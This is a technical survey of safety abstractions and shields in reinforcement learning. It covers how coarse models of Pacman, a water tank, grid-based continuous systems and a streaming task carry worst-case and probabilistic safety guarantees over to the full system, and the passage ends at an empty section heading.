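# Safety Abstractions in Reinforcement Learning: When a Guarantee on a Coarse Model Holds for the Full System

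## What a safety abstraction is and how a shield uses it

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. This includes trying harmful actions, which researchers in safe reinforcement learning look for ways to prevent both during and after training. Some borrow from formal methods, the part of computer science concerned with proving that a system meets its specification. Such a proof needs a model of the agent's environment, but a faithful model often has too many states for a computer to go through. A safety abstraction is a smaller model that leaves out whatever has no bearing on safety. It can be used to compute a shield, a component that restricts the agent to choices compatible with a safety property. The agent still acts in the full environment, called the concrete system, so a proof about the smaller model is useful only if its conclusion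 also holds there.

### The Pacman benchmark

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses a small version of the arcade game Pacman to show how much an abstraction can reduce the number of states. One Pacman, one ghost and a set of coins are on a map of 7 by 10 cells, 28 of them free. Pacman should collect as many coins as possible without meeting the ghost. Each free cell may or may not still hold its coin, so the coins alone allow up to 2^28 configurations, about 268 million, for every arrangement of Pacman and ghost. But the risk of a collision depends only on the positions of the two figures and the directions they face. An abstraction that keeps only this information has 4,624 states, compared with an upper limit of about 1.2 trillion for the full game.

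The *Pacman* page in the documentation of MASA, an open-source library for experiments in safe reinforcement learning, lists a variant of the same small maze with one piece of food in place of the coins. This variant has 9,248 states, twice 4,624, because the food is either there or gone. Each further yes-or-no detail can double the count again, so 28 coins can double it 28 times. Even without coins, a larger map of 15 by 19 cells in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) had more than 100,000 states. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) puts the practical limit of linear programming, an exact method for decision problems with constraints, somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000 states.

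The usual model for such a game is a Markov decision process (MDP). A state is a complete description of the game at one moment: where Pacman and the ghost are, which way they face, and which coins remain. Pacman has five actions, which are moving in one of four directions and staying put. The transition probability P(s, a, s′) is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The randomness in the benchmark comes from the ghost. It takes an available move towards Pacman with probability 0.4 and otherwise picks evenly among its other available moves, so at a junction with three open moves the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to include anything that affects what happens next. It includes the facing directions because moves in this implementation depend on direction as well as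 position.

The reward is 1 whenever Pacman enters a cell with an uncollected coin and 0 otherwise. The agent tries to maximise the expected total, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. A history is the sequence of states and actions so far, s₀a₀s₁a₁…sₙ. For each history, a policy assigns a probability to every available action. A policy that looks only at the latest state is enough for maximising reward alone. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues noted in 2025 that it may not be enough when risk is also limited, because later rewards count for less but later violations do not. The best policy may then need to use more of the history.

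An observation map, usually written α, sends each concrete state s to an abstract state α(s) that keeps only part of the information in s. Applying α to every state of a concrete history gives an abstract history. For Pacman, α removes the coins, so the abstract history is a record of positions, directions and actions.

Besides the map, a safety abstraction includes a model of how the abstract states follow one another, and the choice of map affects whether that model can be accurate. Deleting the coins causes no problem because they affect neither the ghost nor Pacman's movement, so all the concrete states behind one abstract state have the same probabilities of leading to each next abstract state. The small model is an exact quotient if these concrete states also share their available actions and safety labels. If the map deleted the facing directions as well, it would merge states from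 which the same action leads to different positions with different probabilities, and no single set of transition probabilities would be right for the merged state.

The idea is nearly as old as shielding for reinforcement learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) also used Pacman and dropped the collectible items before computing anything about safety, which left models at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full ones.

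### Safety properties and the automata that detect violations

A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Formally, a property is a safety property if every infinite history that violates it has a finite beginning, called a bad prefix, after which no continuation can satisfy the property. For "Pacman never shares a cell with the ghost", the bad prefix ends at the first collision. "Pacman eventually finds the food" is not a safety property, because after any finite number of steps without finding the food, Pacman may still find it. A requirement to reach a goal becomes a safety property if it has a deadline. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count "the drone must reach its target within 30 minutes" as a safety property, since it is violated once 30 minutes pass without arrival.

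Because bad prefixes are finite, a finite automaton can detect them. This is a machine with a fixed, finite set of states that moves from one to the next with each new observation. A good small example comes from a water tank in Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. To limit wear, the tank's inflow valve has to keep each new setting for at least three seconds. For the opening half of that rule, with one observation per second and a valve that starts out closed, five automaton states are enough:

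| Current automaton state | Next state if the valve is open | Next state if the valve is closed |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Open for 1 second | Closed |
| Open for 1 second | Open for 2 seconds | Violation |
| Open for 2 seconds | Open for 3 seconds or more | Violation |
| Open for 3 seconds or more | Open for 3 seconds or more | Closed |
| Violation | Violation | Violation |

The sequence closed, open, open, closed ends in the violation state. Nothing the valve does later can change that state, so the sequence is a bad prefix. Any safety property written in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "next" and "until", also has a finite automaton that recognises exactly its bad prefixes.

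An automaton records what has happened but does not model what the environment can do next. To plan ahead, one combines it with the environment model in a product, whose states are pairs (s, q) of an environment state and an automaton state. When an action takes the environment from s to s′, the automaton moves from q to the state its table gives for the new observation. The transition probabilities are those of the environment because the automaton is deterministic.

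In the tank, the product reveals a danger that neither part reveals alone. The tank must stay below 100 litres, the inflow is at most 2 litres per second, and the outflow may be zero. At 94 litres with the valve closed, the level is safe and the rules allow the valve to open, but opening it commits the controller to three seconds of inflow. That could add 6 litres and bring the tank to 100. From 93 litres the level can reach at most 99, so the shield that Alshiekh and colleagues computed blocks opening the valve above 93 litres.

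After this construction, every safety property becomes a requirement to avoid the product states whose automaton state is "violation". The product can be much larger than the original model because the two state counts multiply. One grid world in the 2026 experiments has 225 cells and a rule that after touching a bomb the agent must reach a medic within ten steps and stay there for one more. The automaton for this rule has 22 states, so the product has 4,950. Plain ghost avoidance needs only two automaton states, "no collision yet" and "collision". The second is still useful because in MASA's implementation the game continues after a collision, and the later positions don't show that one happened.

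### Where the shield sits

Alshiekh and colleagues took the shield from work on reactive systems, which are programs that respond continuously to their surroundings, and adapted it to learning agents. They described two places to put the shield.

At each step, a preemptive shield computes the set of safe actions before the agent acts. The agent then picks from that set, so it still makes the final decision. This arrangement is simple when the learning algorithm has a version that accepts a list of forbidden actions, as several standard algorithms do.

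A post-posed shield sits between the agent and the environment and replaces any unsafe action the agent picks with a safe one. This requires almost nothing of the learning algorithm, but it complicates learning because, after a substitution, the agent receives the reward for an action it did not choose. Alshiekh and colleagues considered two remedies: penalizing the agent for the unsafe choice, or crediting that choice with the substitute's reward. With either remedy, the trained policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training. The agent can reduce the interference by giving the shield a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one.

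In both arrangements, the shield can operate on the abstraction. The 2026 shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues is preemptive. It uses the abstract state α(s) and its own memory, which includes the automaton state, to limit which probability distributions over actions the agent may use. The agent itself sees the coins and can take them into account when planning its route.

### Checking one policy and restricting many

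Shielding differs from verification, the older use of such models. Verification applies to a fixed policy, which gives every choice of action a definite probability. With the policy fixed, the MDP has no decisions left, only chance, so one can compute the probability that a bad prefix occurs and compare it with a limit. The result applies only to that policy. A learning agent changes its policy with every update, so a certificate for an earlier version is no evidence about the current one.

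A shield restricts the agent to a set of policies but does not choose among them. The safety proof must therefore cover every policy in that set, including those the agent will never try. Because it does, the guarantee holds from the first training step, however badly or slowly the agent learns. One can also put a post-posed shield around a finished but unverified policy. This makes the combination safe but does not verify the policy itself.

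A competent Pacman policy goes where the coins are, so it may turn left in one concrete state and right in another even though both have the same abstract state. The abstract model alone cannot give the probability that this policy meets the ghost, because the abstract state does not determine what the policy will do. A shield avoids this problem by constraining the agent's choice at each combination of abstract state and shield memory state, however the agent chooses among the permitted actions.

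### Soundness and completeness

A shield is sound if every policy it permits is safe in the concrete system. It is complete if every safe policy of the concrete system can be reproduced under the shield. In the formal definition by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, a policy can be reproduced if the shield permits a policy that gives every sequence of concrete states and actions the same probability as the original policy does.

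Soundness and completeness are independent. Without a shield, the agent can follow every safe policy but also every unsafe one, which is completeness without soundness. Soundness without completeness is more common and harder to notice. Suppose the water tank's outflow never drops below half a litre per second, but the engineer doesn't know this. Opening the valve at 94 litres would then bring the level to 98.5 at most. The shield still forbids it, because the abstraction allows for an outflow of zero. The guarantee is valid, but the shield rules out some policies that are safe in this tank.

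Such losses reduce reward but don't appear in a record of violations. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe an earlier shield by Robert Reed and Morteza Lahijanian as sound but overly conservative. They prove that their own shield is sound without any condition on how abstract histories relate to concrete ones. But their result that the shield loses little or no reward compared with the best safe policy assumes conditional determinism, which means that each reachable abstract history fits only one possible concrete history.

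### "Never" and "with probability at most p"

What counts as safe in these definitions depends on the guarantee required. The 2017 shields give an absolute guarantee that, if the abstraction is correct, no history violates the property, whatever the environment does. Jansen and colleagues objected that this can restrict the agent too much, and that a policy that never fails may not exist in a stochastic environment. The alternative allows violations with probability at most p. In the 2026 Pacman benchmark, p is 0.05, so a policy that runs into the ghost in one episode out of twenty, on average, still counts as safe.

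The limit p applies to a whole run, so the average risk allowed per step is much smaller than p when runs are long. The 2025 experiment on the larger Pacman map allowed a collision probability of 0.01 over episodes of up to 1,000 steps, which is about one in 100,000 per step if spread evenly. Könighofer and colleagues point out that an event with a very small probability at every step will eventually happen if the run never ends, so they often bound the risk over a fixed number of steps, such as the length of a mission.

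It also means that checking actions one at a time may not be enough. The shield used by Jansen and colleagues permits an action if δ times its risk is no greater than the risk of the safest available action, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. If the safest action has a risk of 0.02, the limit is 0.04, but if it has a risk of 0.4, the limit is 0.8. The rule does not keep the total risk below a chosen p.

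A fixed ceiling for each action does not solve this problem. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with a cautious action A and a risky action B, in which a policy stays within a total risk of 0.1 over four steps if it takes B at most once. A shield that checks only whether the agent could still keep to the limit from now on will permit B at the first step, since A is available afterwards. It will permit B at the second and third steps for the same reason. An agent that takes B each time exceeds the limit, even though each decision passed the check. Könighofer and colleagues accept this weakness in exchange for a shield that is easy to compute and seldom interferes. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues object in their 2025 paper that the approach of Jansen's group can violate safety in practice. Their own shield keeps track of the violation budget, which is the remaining probability with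 which the policy may break the property.

In their tutorial, Goodall and colleagues match each type of guarantee to what is known about the environment. A conservative abstraction supports worst-case guarantees, and known transition probabilities support a numerical bound such as p. If the probabilities are estimated from data, the bound holds only with high confidence or is supported only by test results.

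## Worst-case proofs: safety when the abstraction covers every possible behaviour

An absolute guarantee means that no history ever violates the property. It requires only that the abstraction allow everything the concrete system can do. The abstraction may also allow things the system never does, and it ignores probabilities. If the ghost in Pacman turned left only once in a million moves, a worst-case abstraction would still list the left turn as possible and treat it like any other move.

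### An automaton that accepts everything possible

Alshiekh and colleagues state this requirement precisely. Their observation map, which they call an observer function, assigns a label α(s) to each concrete state s. A finite automaton then reads the labels and actions in order. It resembles the automata that detect bad prefixes, but it enters its rejecting state when the environment does something the abstraction rules out. For every sequence s₀a₀s₁a₁… that the MDP can produce, the automaton must read α(s₀)a₀α(s₁)a₁… without entering that state.

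Their water tank example shows how little such an automaton needs to contain. A heater keeps the water warm, and the agent should learn to save energy, although nobody knows exactly how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The abstraction leaves this out and includes only the limits on flow: the inflow is between 1 and 2 litres per second when the valve is open and 0 when it is closed, and the outflow is between 0 and 1 in either case. The level therefore changes by between 0 and +2 litres per second when the valve is open, and by between −1 and 0 when it is closed. The automaton rejects a sequence in which the level rises by 3 litres in one second, but accepts many sequences that a particular tank may never produce, such as an hour without outflow.

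Alshiekh and colleagues assume the automaton is given. In practice, an engineer has to derive it from knowledge of the system or learn it from data, which gives only a statistical guarantee.

### The safety game

An action can lead to a safety violation many steps later, so the shield has to look ahead. Alshiekh and colleagues do this with a two-player game. Each game state pairs the current state of the automaton for the safety property with that of the automaton for the abstraction. In each turn, the environment player picks a label, the system player responds with an action, and both automata advance. The system player loses if the property automaton reaches its violation state while the abstraction automaton is still accepting. If the abstraction automaton rejects first, the system player wins, because the environment player has made an impossible move.

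The winning region W is the set of game states from which the system player can play forever without losing. To compute W, one starts with all states in which the system player has not yet lost, then repeatedly deletes every state in which the environment player can choose a label that leaves no action leading to a remaining state. The process stops when there are no more states to delete, which must happen because the number of states is finite. In game state g with label l, the shield permits exactly those actions that lead to a state in W.

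For the water tank, the game has 602 states once all lost states count as one error state and all states after an impossible move count as one "paradise state". That number fits 100 water levels times six phases of the valve, plus the two merged states. Besides the 100-litre limit and the three-second rule, the property requires that the tank never runs dry. With whole litres, the elimination is short enough to do by hand, and it leaves these levels:

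| Phase of the valve | Seconds it must still keep its setting | Levels in the winning region |
|---|---|---|
| Open for 1 second | 2 | 1 to 95 |
| Open for 2 seconds | 1 | 1 to 97 |
| Open for 3 seconds or more | 0 | 1 to 99 |
| Closed for 1 second | 2 | 3 to 99 |
| Closed for 2 seconds | 1 | 2 to 99 |
| Closed for 3 seconds or more | 0 | 1 to 99 |

A valve that has been open for two seconds must stay open for one more, which can add 2 litres, so the first round of elimination deletes levels 98 and 99 for this phase. A valve that has been open for one second must enter that phase next, possibly with 2 litres more, so only levels up to 95 remain. Opening a closed valve leads to the one-second phase, again with up to 2 litres more, which gives the familiar upper threshold of 95 − 2 = 93 litres.

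The lower threshold follows in the same way. Once the controller closes the valve, the tank gets no inflow for three seconds and can lose 3 litres. At least 1 litre must remain, so the shield permits closing only when the tank holds at least 4 litres. Closing at 3 litres might well be safe, since the outflow could be zero, but the abstraction does not guarantee this. The system player can still win in most of the 602 states.

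### The correctness proof

The proof that the shield is sound has five steps.

1. The initial game state lies in W. If it does not, no shield can guarantee the property on the basis of this abstraction.
2. From any state in W, whatever label comes next, at least one action leads back into W. Otherwise the elimination would have deleted the state. The shield therefore never leaves the agent without a permitted action.
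3. The shield permits only actions that lead into W. By induction on the number of steps, the run stays in W, whichever permitted actions the agent picks.
4. In every state of W, either the property is intact or the abstraction automaton has already rejected.
5. The concrete system produces only sequences that the abstraction automaton accepts. The second possibility in step 4 therefore never arises, and the property holds.

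The argument does not refer to the learning algorithm, so the guarantee holds even for an untrained agent. The first four steps concern a finite game that a computer can check. Only the fifth concerns the concrete system, and its truth depends on whether the engineer got the inflow and outflow right. The proof also does not use the number of concrete histories that fit one abstract history.

### What minimal interference means

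Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield is minimally interfering, which is a weaker property than completeness. If the shield blocks an action a, then after a the environment player can force a violation within finitely many steps without leaving the abstraction. One MDP that fits the abstraction chooses evenly, at each step, among all the continuations the abstraction allows. In this MDP every finite sequence that the abstraction allows has a positive probability, so after a there is some chance of a violation no matter what the agent does. A shield that permitted a would be unsafe in this MDP, so a shield that has to work for every environment that fits the abstraction must block a.

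The real tank may not behave like that MDP. For example, if its outflow never drops below half a litre per second, the shield still blocks some safe actions even though it is minimally interfering. The theorem only compares the shield with others that have the same limited information, so it does not guarantee that every safe policy of the concrete system remains available. To recover the lost policies, an engineer has to add more knowledge to the abstraction.

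### When the real system leaves the abstraction

Suppose a pipe fault raises the inflow to 4 litres per second. As soon as the level climbs by more than 2 litres in a second, the abstraction automaton rejects and the game enters the paradise state. That state belongs to W and every action there leads back to it, so the shield permits every action from then on. This convention is right for the proof, because the system player only has to succeed in environments that conform to the abstraction. In a real plant, however, it means that protection ends just when something unforeseen happens. An engineer can detect that moment, since by step 4 the property cannot fail before the abstraction automaton rejects, but a sudden jump from 93 to 100 litres would give no advance warning.

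In control theory, *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers* (2026) defines the margin for each pair of an abstract state and a control input as the largest disturbance under which all successors still lie inside a chosen target set. The tank has the same kind of margin. Someone who opens the valve at 90 litres could cope with an inflow of 3 litres per second for three seconds, but someone who opens it at 93 litres has no margin left. A shield that only permits or blocks actions does not distinguish these two cases.

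### Simulation relations

Control theorists work on the same problem, but they call a policy a controller and usually state the condition on the abstraction for a single step instead of a whole sequence.

The basic notion is simulation. An abstract model simulates a concrete system if, whenever an abstract state stands for a concrete state x and the system can move from x to x′, the model can move from that abstract state to one that stands for x′. This is enough to verify a system with a fixed policy, because if the model never reaches a bad state, neither does the system. Finding a safe policy requires a stronger condition, because the model may contain steps that the system cannot take, and a controller could rely on one of them to avoid a bad state.

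Alternating simulation avoids this by separating the controller's choices from the environment's. For every action available in an abstract state, each concrete state that the abstract state represents must have an action whose possible outcomes all correspond to outcomes of the abstract action. Calbert, Girard and Jungers (2024), in *Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control*, credit Rajeev Alur and colleagues with proving in 1998 that, under this condition, any controller for the abstract model has a counterpart that works in the concrete system.

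That counterpart can be difficult to run. When an abstract action has several possible outcomes, the model does not determine which one occurred, so the controller has to get some information from the concrete system at every step. Under alternating simulation, it may need the exact concrete state. Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, show this with an example of three concrete states, two of which share one abstract state. In the first of these two, action 1 leads to the third state and action 0 changes nothing. In the second, the effects of the two actions are swapped. The abstract model has an action that leads from the shared abstract state to the third state, and alternating simulation holds because some action has that effect in each concrete state. But a controller that receives only the abstract state must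 take the same action in both concrete states, so it gets stuck in one of them.

Their second example shows that a controller may also need memory. The abstract states overlap, so one concrete state belongs to two abstract states, and the abstract controller prescribes a different action in each. In the abstract model, the route taken so far determines which of the two applies. The concrete state does not include this information, so the concrete controller has to store it. In general, the controller has to run the whole abstract model alongside the system, and according to Reissig and colleagues such a model can have millions of states and billions of transitions.

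Their remedy is a stricter condition called a feedback refinement relation. It requires the concrete action to be the same as the abstract one. *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) states it for the simple case in which each concrete state s has exactly one abstract state α(s). Every action available in α(s) must be available in s, and for each such action a

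α(F(s, a)) ⊆ F̂(α(s), a),

where F gives the set of possible next states in the concrete system and F̂ the set in the abstract model. In words, wherever the action can lead, the model already lists the corresponding abstract state. The concrete controller is then just the abstract controller with α(s) as its input. It needs neither the exact state nor a copy of the model. Reissig and colleagues also prove the converse: if this simple connection works for every abstract controller, the relation must be a feedback refinement relation.

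This is the natural condition for shields, because the agent proposes concrete actions and the shield has to judge them. Applying the inclusion step by step also shows that every concrete history maps to a history of the abstract model. Alshiekh and colleagues impose this requirement on their automaton, and the inclusion gives a version of it that can be checked locally.

Using a single action for a whole region makes the model more nondeterministic. If the system tends to drift outwards in a region, a controller with exact state information could keep it in the middle by pushing left on the right side and right on the left side. With a single action, the outcomes spread over several neighbouring regions, and the model has to list them all. Calbert, Girard and Jungers note that this can make the abstract problem unsolvable. Calbert, Mattenet and colleagues (2024), in *Memoryless concretization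 relation*, describe a compromise that lets the action depend on the exact state but requires no running copy of the model. They prove that it coincides with alternating simulation when the abstract states do not overlap.

| Relation | Concrete action that carries out an abstract action | What the concrete controller needs |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating simulation | Can depend on the exact state | The exact state and, if abstract states overlap, a running copy of the model |
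| Memoryless concretization | Can depend on the exact state | The exact state |
| Feedback refinement | The same action | The abstract state |

### Cutting a continuous space into cells

Positions, speeds and angles vary continuously, so there are infinitely many concrete states. The usual abstraction divides the state space into a rectangular grid and treats each cell as one abstract state. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses a unicycle with two position coordinates and a heading as its running example. Dividing each of these three dimensions into ten intervals gives 1,000 cells, and every further dimension divided the same way would multiply that number by ten.

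*Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) uses worst-case transitions. Action a can lead from cell C to cell C′ if it can take at least one state in C to at least one state in C′. This drops all probabilities, whereas a grid with interval probabilities would keep some information about them. As in the tank example, the elimination starts with the cells that lie entirely within the safe set and removes a cell if each action has at least one possible successor outside the remaining set. A shield for the surviving cells is also a shield for all concrete states inside them.

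The converse does not hold, and the abstraction can lose every safe state. Brorholt and colleagues give the example of a point that circles the origin, with a disc-shaped obstacle in the centre. There is only one action, and every state outside the obstacle is safe because the point stays at the same distance from the origin. They divide the plane into cells of side 1 and find that the elimination removes all of them. Some states in a cell next to the obstacle's cells move into one of those cells, so the elimination removes that cell too. It then removes the cell's neighbours for the same reason, and continues outwards. No real trajectory moves inwards like this. The steps in the abstract path don't connect, because each can start at a different point in the cell from where the previous step ended, and the grid does not record the difference. *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions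 and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (2025) notes that dividing up the state space generally produces a nondeterministic abstraction, even when the system itself is deterministic.

### Changing the coordinates

A finer grid can help, but it needs many more cells. Brorholt and colleagues change the coordinates instead. In the circle example, they replace x and y with an angle and a radius. The radius never changes, so no cell outside the obstacle leads to one that touches it, and the elimination removes no further cells.

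In general, a transformation f maps the original state space to a new one, in which the grid lies. To find the successors of a cell C in this grid under action a, one maps C back to the original states, applies the known dynamics, and maps the result forward again, which gives f(δ(f⁻¹(C), a)), where δ gives the set of possible next states. The resulting shield is sound for any f, because a concrete state s always belongs to f⁻¹(f(s)), so the calculation includes its real successors. If f maps several states to one, the calculation includes the successors of all of them, which makes the shield more conservative but still safe.

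They tested the idea on three models:

| Model | New coordinates | Cells before | Cells after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite among obstacles | Angle, radius | 176,400 | 27,300 | 2 min 41 s | 10 s |
| Bouncing ball | Energy, velocity | 520,000 | 650 | 19 min | 1.3 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | Angle, shifted angular velocity | 900 | 400 | 0.51 s | 0.24 s |

The bouncing ball gains the most. A player has to keep it bouncing by hitting it, which works only when it is at least 4 metres up. Height and velocity change throughout the flight, but mechanical energy stays constant. For a 1-kilogram ball at height p and velocity v, this energy is 9.81p + v²/2. Velocity works well as the second coordinate, but with height every cell is classified as unsafe, because energy and height do not determine whether the ball is rising or falling.

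For the pole, Brorholt and colleagues knew of no useful constant. A 20 by 20 grid (400 cells) in the original coordinates left no safe cells. They therefore stopped the elimination after three rounds, fitted a cubic curve through the middle of the region that was still safe, and measured angular velocity from that curve. In the new coordinates, 400 cells were enough.

These savings are approximate. Brorholt and colleagues chose the grid sizes by eye so that the plots of the two shields looked alike, and neither shield in a pair permits everything the other does. The 19-minute figure for the ball seems to come from an earlier study by the group, which used a finer grid of 3.6 million cells. Still, an 800-fold reduction in the number of cells is large enough that such imprecision matters little. The better fit also improved the agents' results. In the satellite model, agents trained in the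 original coordinates scored 0.786 on average under the original shield and 1.499 under the transformed one. The original grid had marked a large area around the central obstacle as unsafe, although moving straight ahead there was harmless.

### Where the implementations depart from the theorem

The soundness theorem assumes that the model lists every possible successor of every cell. The experiments do not fully meet this assumption because they use a method from *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023). The method simulates the system from a few evenly spaced points in each cell and records where they end up, so it can miss a successor. The shield may then permit a dangerous action.

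In the 2023 study by Brorholt and colleagues, a tool that provably covers all successors needed 41 hours for the bouncing ball, while simulation from 16 points per cell took 19 minutes on the same grid. With a coarser grid and only 4 points per cell, they found an unsafe run. With 16 points or more, they found none in a million episodes, even though the agent picked its actions at random. They suggest that small errors often do no harm because the shield works with whole cells, so a missed outcome matters only if no other sample lands in the same cell. That is a plausible explanation for the good test results, but sampling provides statistical evidence of safety rather than a worst-case proof.

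The group's newer tool, *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025), also relies on simulation. It automates the procedure and then merges neighbouring cells with the same permitted actions. The merging shrinks a shield for the ball from 1.43 million cells to 2,972 regions. With the energy coordinate, the tool needed 5 seconds and 1,300 cells, which it could merge into 79 regions.

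Two of the tool's settings can easily stop an abstraction from covering the concrete system. The first lets a user leave variables out of the grid, as Pacman's shield leaves out the coins. The simulations then hold each omitted variable at its initial value, whereas a conservative abstraction would have to consider all its values. This is harmless for a variable that only counts costs, but Brorholt and colleagues warn that omitting the wrong variable can make the shield unsound. The second setting determines what happens when a simulation leaves the grid. By default the tool reports an error, but the user can instead declare all states outside the grid safe or unsafe. If they count as safe, the shield is more permissive and has the same gap as the paradise state. If they count as unsafe, the shield forbids hitting a ball that is already fast.

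Work on both size and caution continued in 2026. *CSymPlan* (2026) applies worst-case abstractions to robot arms with many joints. It computes the controller on a lower-dimensional model of the space in which the arm operates, which avoids a grid over all the joint angles. *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* (2026) addresses a question that minimal interference leaves open, namely how much of the concrete system's safe region a sound abstraction can lose. It builds two abstractions for monotone systems, in which larger starting values lead to larger later values, as more water in the tank now means more water later. The first yields a sound controller that covers part of the region where safety is achievable. The second yields a controller that can't be used for control, but its region is certain to contain every state where safety is achievable. The sound controller can therefore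 miss no more than the gap between the two regions. In a vehicle example with 280 by 60 cells, it covered almost the entire region in which any controller could keep the vehicle safe.

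## Probabilistic proofs: safety when merged states have the same abstract dynamics

A bound on probability is harder to carry over to the concrete system than a worst-case guarantee. For example, a guarantee that Pacman meets the ghost in at most 5% of episodes requires the abstract model's transition probabilities to be correct for every concrete state merged into an abstract state. The exact quotient meets this requirement.

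### The exact quotient

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give the definition in their 2026 paper. For an ordinary MDP, an observation map α qualifies if any two concrete states s and s′ with the same abstract state agree on three things:

1. their labels, which are the facts the safety property refers to, such as "collision";
2. their available actions;
3. the probability, under each action, of moving to each abstract state.

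Written out, the last requirement says that for every action a and every abstract state ξ,

Σ P(s, a, u) = Σ P(s′, a, u),

where both sums run over the concrete states u with α(u) = ξ. The quotient is the MDP on the abstract states that takes its labels, actions and summed probabilities from any concrete state behind each abstract state. It makes no difference which one. The concrete system may even have infinitely many states, as long as the quotient has finitely many.

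One of their benchmarks, a media streaming task, is small enough to check by hand. The agent manages a data buffer with 20 possible levels. In each step a packet leaves the buffer with probability 0.7, and a new one arrives with probability 0.1 if the agent chooses "slow" or 0.9 if it chooses "fast". The agent loses one point of reward whenever the buffer is empty. There is also a danger level, which starts at 0 and must not go above 20 during a run of 100 steps. It changes by at most one per step:

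| Action | Danger rises | Danger stays the same | Danger falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Fast | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A concrete state consists of the danger level, the buffer level and the time step, which gives 22 × 20 × 101 = 44,440 combinations. The shield's observation map drops the buffer level, leaving 22 × 101 = 2,222.

This merge passes the test. Take danger level 19, buffer level 3 and the action "fast". If arrivals and departures are independent, the buffer rises with probability 0.27, stays the same with 0.66 and falls with 0.07. The move to danger level 20 consists of three concrete transitions, with probabilities 0.216, 0.528 and 0.056, which add up to 0.8. With an empty buffer, no packet can leave, so the individual probabilities are different, but they still add up to 0.8, and the definition requires only these totals to match.

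Merging danger levels 19 and 20 fails the test, even though both levels are safe and offer the same actions, because "fast" leads to a violation with probability 0.8 from level 20 and 0 from level 19. Using the average, 0.4, for the merged state can understate the risk. The agent can see the exact level, so it can choose "fast" at level 20 and avoid it at level 19, and the real risk at level 20 is twice the average. An average is right only for a particular mix of concrete states, and the agent's policy influences that mix.

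The abstraction has to keep the time step for a similar reason. At level 20, "fast" causes a violation with probability 0.8 if one step is left, but nothing more can happen after the last step.

### Where the condition comes from

The requirement of equal totals is much older than shielding. Kemeny and Snell (1976) state it in their textbook *Finite Markov Chains*, first published in 1960, for Markov chains, which are like MDPs without actions. They call a chain lumpable for a given grouping of its states if, for any two groups, all states in one group have the same total probability of moving to the other. These shared totals are then the transition probabilities of a smaller chain. The condition is also necessary, because if it fails, the sequence of groups is not a Markov chain for some starting distributions.

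Computer scientists arrived at the same equality through bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if each can match whatever the other does, step by step. Larsen and Skou (1989), in *Bisimulation Through Probabilistic Testing (Preliminary Report)*, extended this notion to systems with several actions and random outcomes. They required that, for every action, bisimilar states have equal probabilities of moving into each class of bisimilar states.

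Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, applied the idea to planning and added an algorithm. Starting from any initial grouping of the states, the algorithm splits groups until it reaches the coarsest refinement that satisfies the condition, much as older algorithms do to minimise automata. In the streaming task, leaving the clock aside, one can start with danger level 21, which is the violation, in one group and levels 0 to 20 in another. Only level 20 can reach level 21 in one step, so the algorithm splits it from the larger group. Of the levels left in that group, only 19 can reach 20 in one step, so the algorithm splits it off next. After 20 splits, every danger level has its own group. No split separates two buffer levels, so nobody has to specify in advance that the buffer is irrelevant. Dean and Givan designed the algorithm to work on a compact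 description in terms of variables, without listing every state, which is essential for a game with a trillion states.

This definition does not capture all redundancy. On a square grid that is symmetric about its diagonal, going east from one cell has the same effect as going north from its mirror image, but the two cells are equivalent only if the actions are renamed. Balaraman Ravindran and Andrew Barto allowed such renaming in 2002 with MDP homomorphisms, which map states to abstract states and translate the actions separately for each state. The quotient of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues does not allow it, since it compares the same action in both states. This reduces compression but keeps the shield simple. With renaming, a shield that receives only the abstract state could not determine whether a proposed "east" is the safe direction or its mirror image, so someone would have to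 translate the action first. Feedback refinement relations rule out state-dependent actions for the same reason.

### Robust MDPs as a game

So far, each action in each state has had one known probability distribution. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove their 2026 results for robust MDPs, in which each action in each state has a set of possible distributions. In the streaming task, for example, an engineer might know only that "fast" raises the danger level with probability between 0.7 and 0.9.

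A robust MDP describes a game between the agent and an adversary. The agent picks an action based on the history. The adversary, who also knows the history, then picks a distribution from the set for that state and action, and the next state is drawn from it. A policy is safe only if its violation probability is at most p against every adversary. The real system corresponds to the adversary that always picks the true distribution, so the guarantee covers it as long as the sets contain the true distributions. Obtaining such sets from data is a statistical problem with its own guarantees.

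The adversary has more freedom than most real systems. It may choose 0.9 for "fast" in one step and 0.7 in the next, although the true probability is probably fixed. This makes the guarantee more cautious, but it also makes the computation feasible because the worst choice can be worked out separately for each state and action. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that finding the best robust policy is NP-hard in general if the choices in different states depend on each other.

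In the exact quotient of a robust MDP, two merged states must have the same set of distributions over abstract states for each action. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which every set contains one distribution.

### The lowest achievable risk

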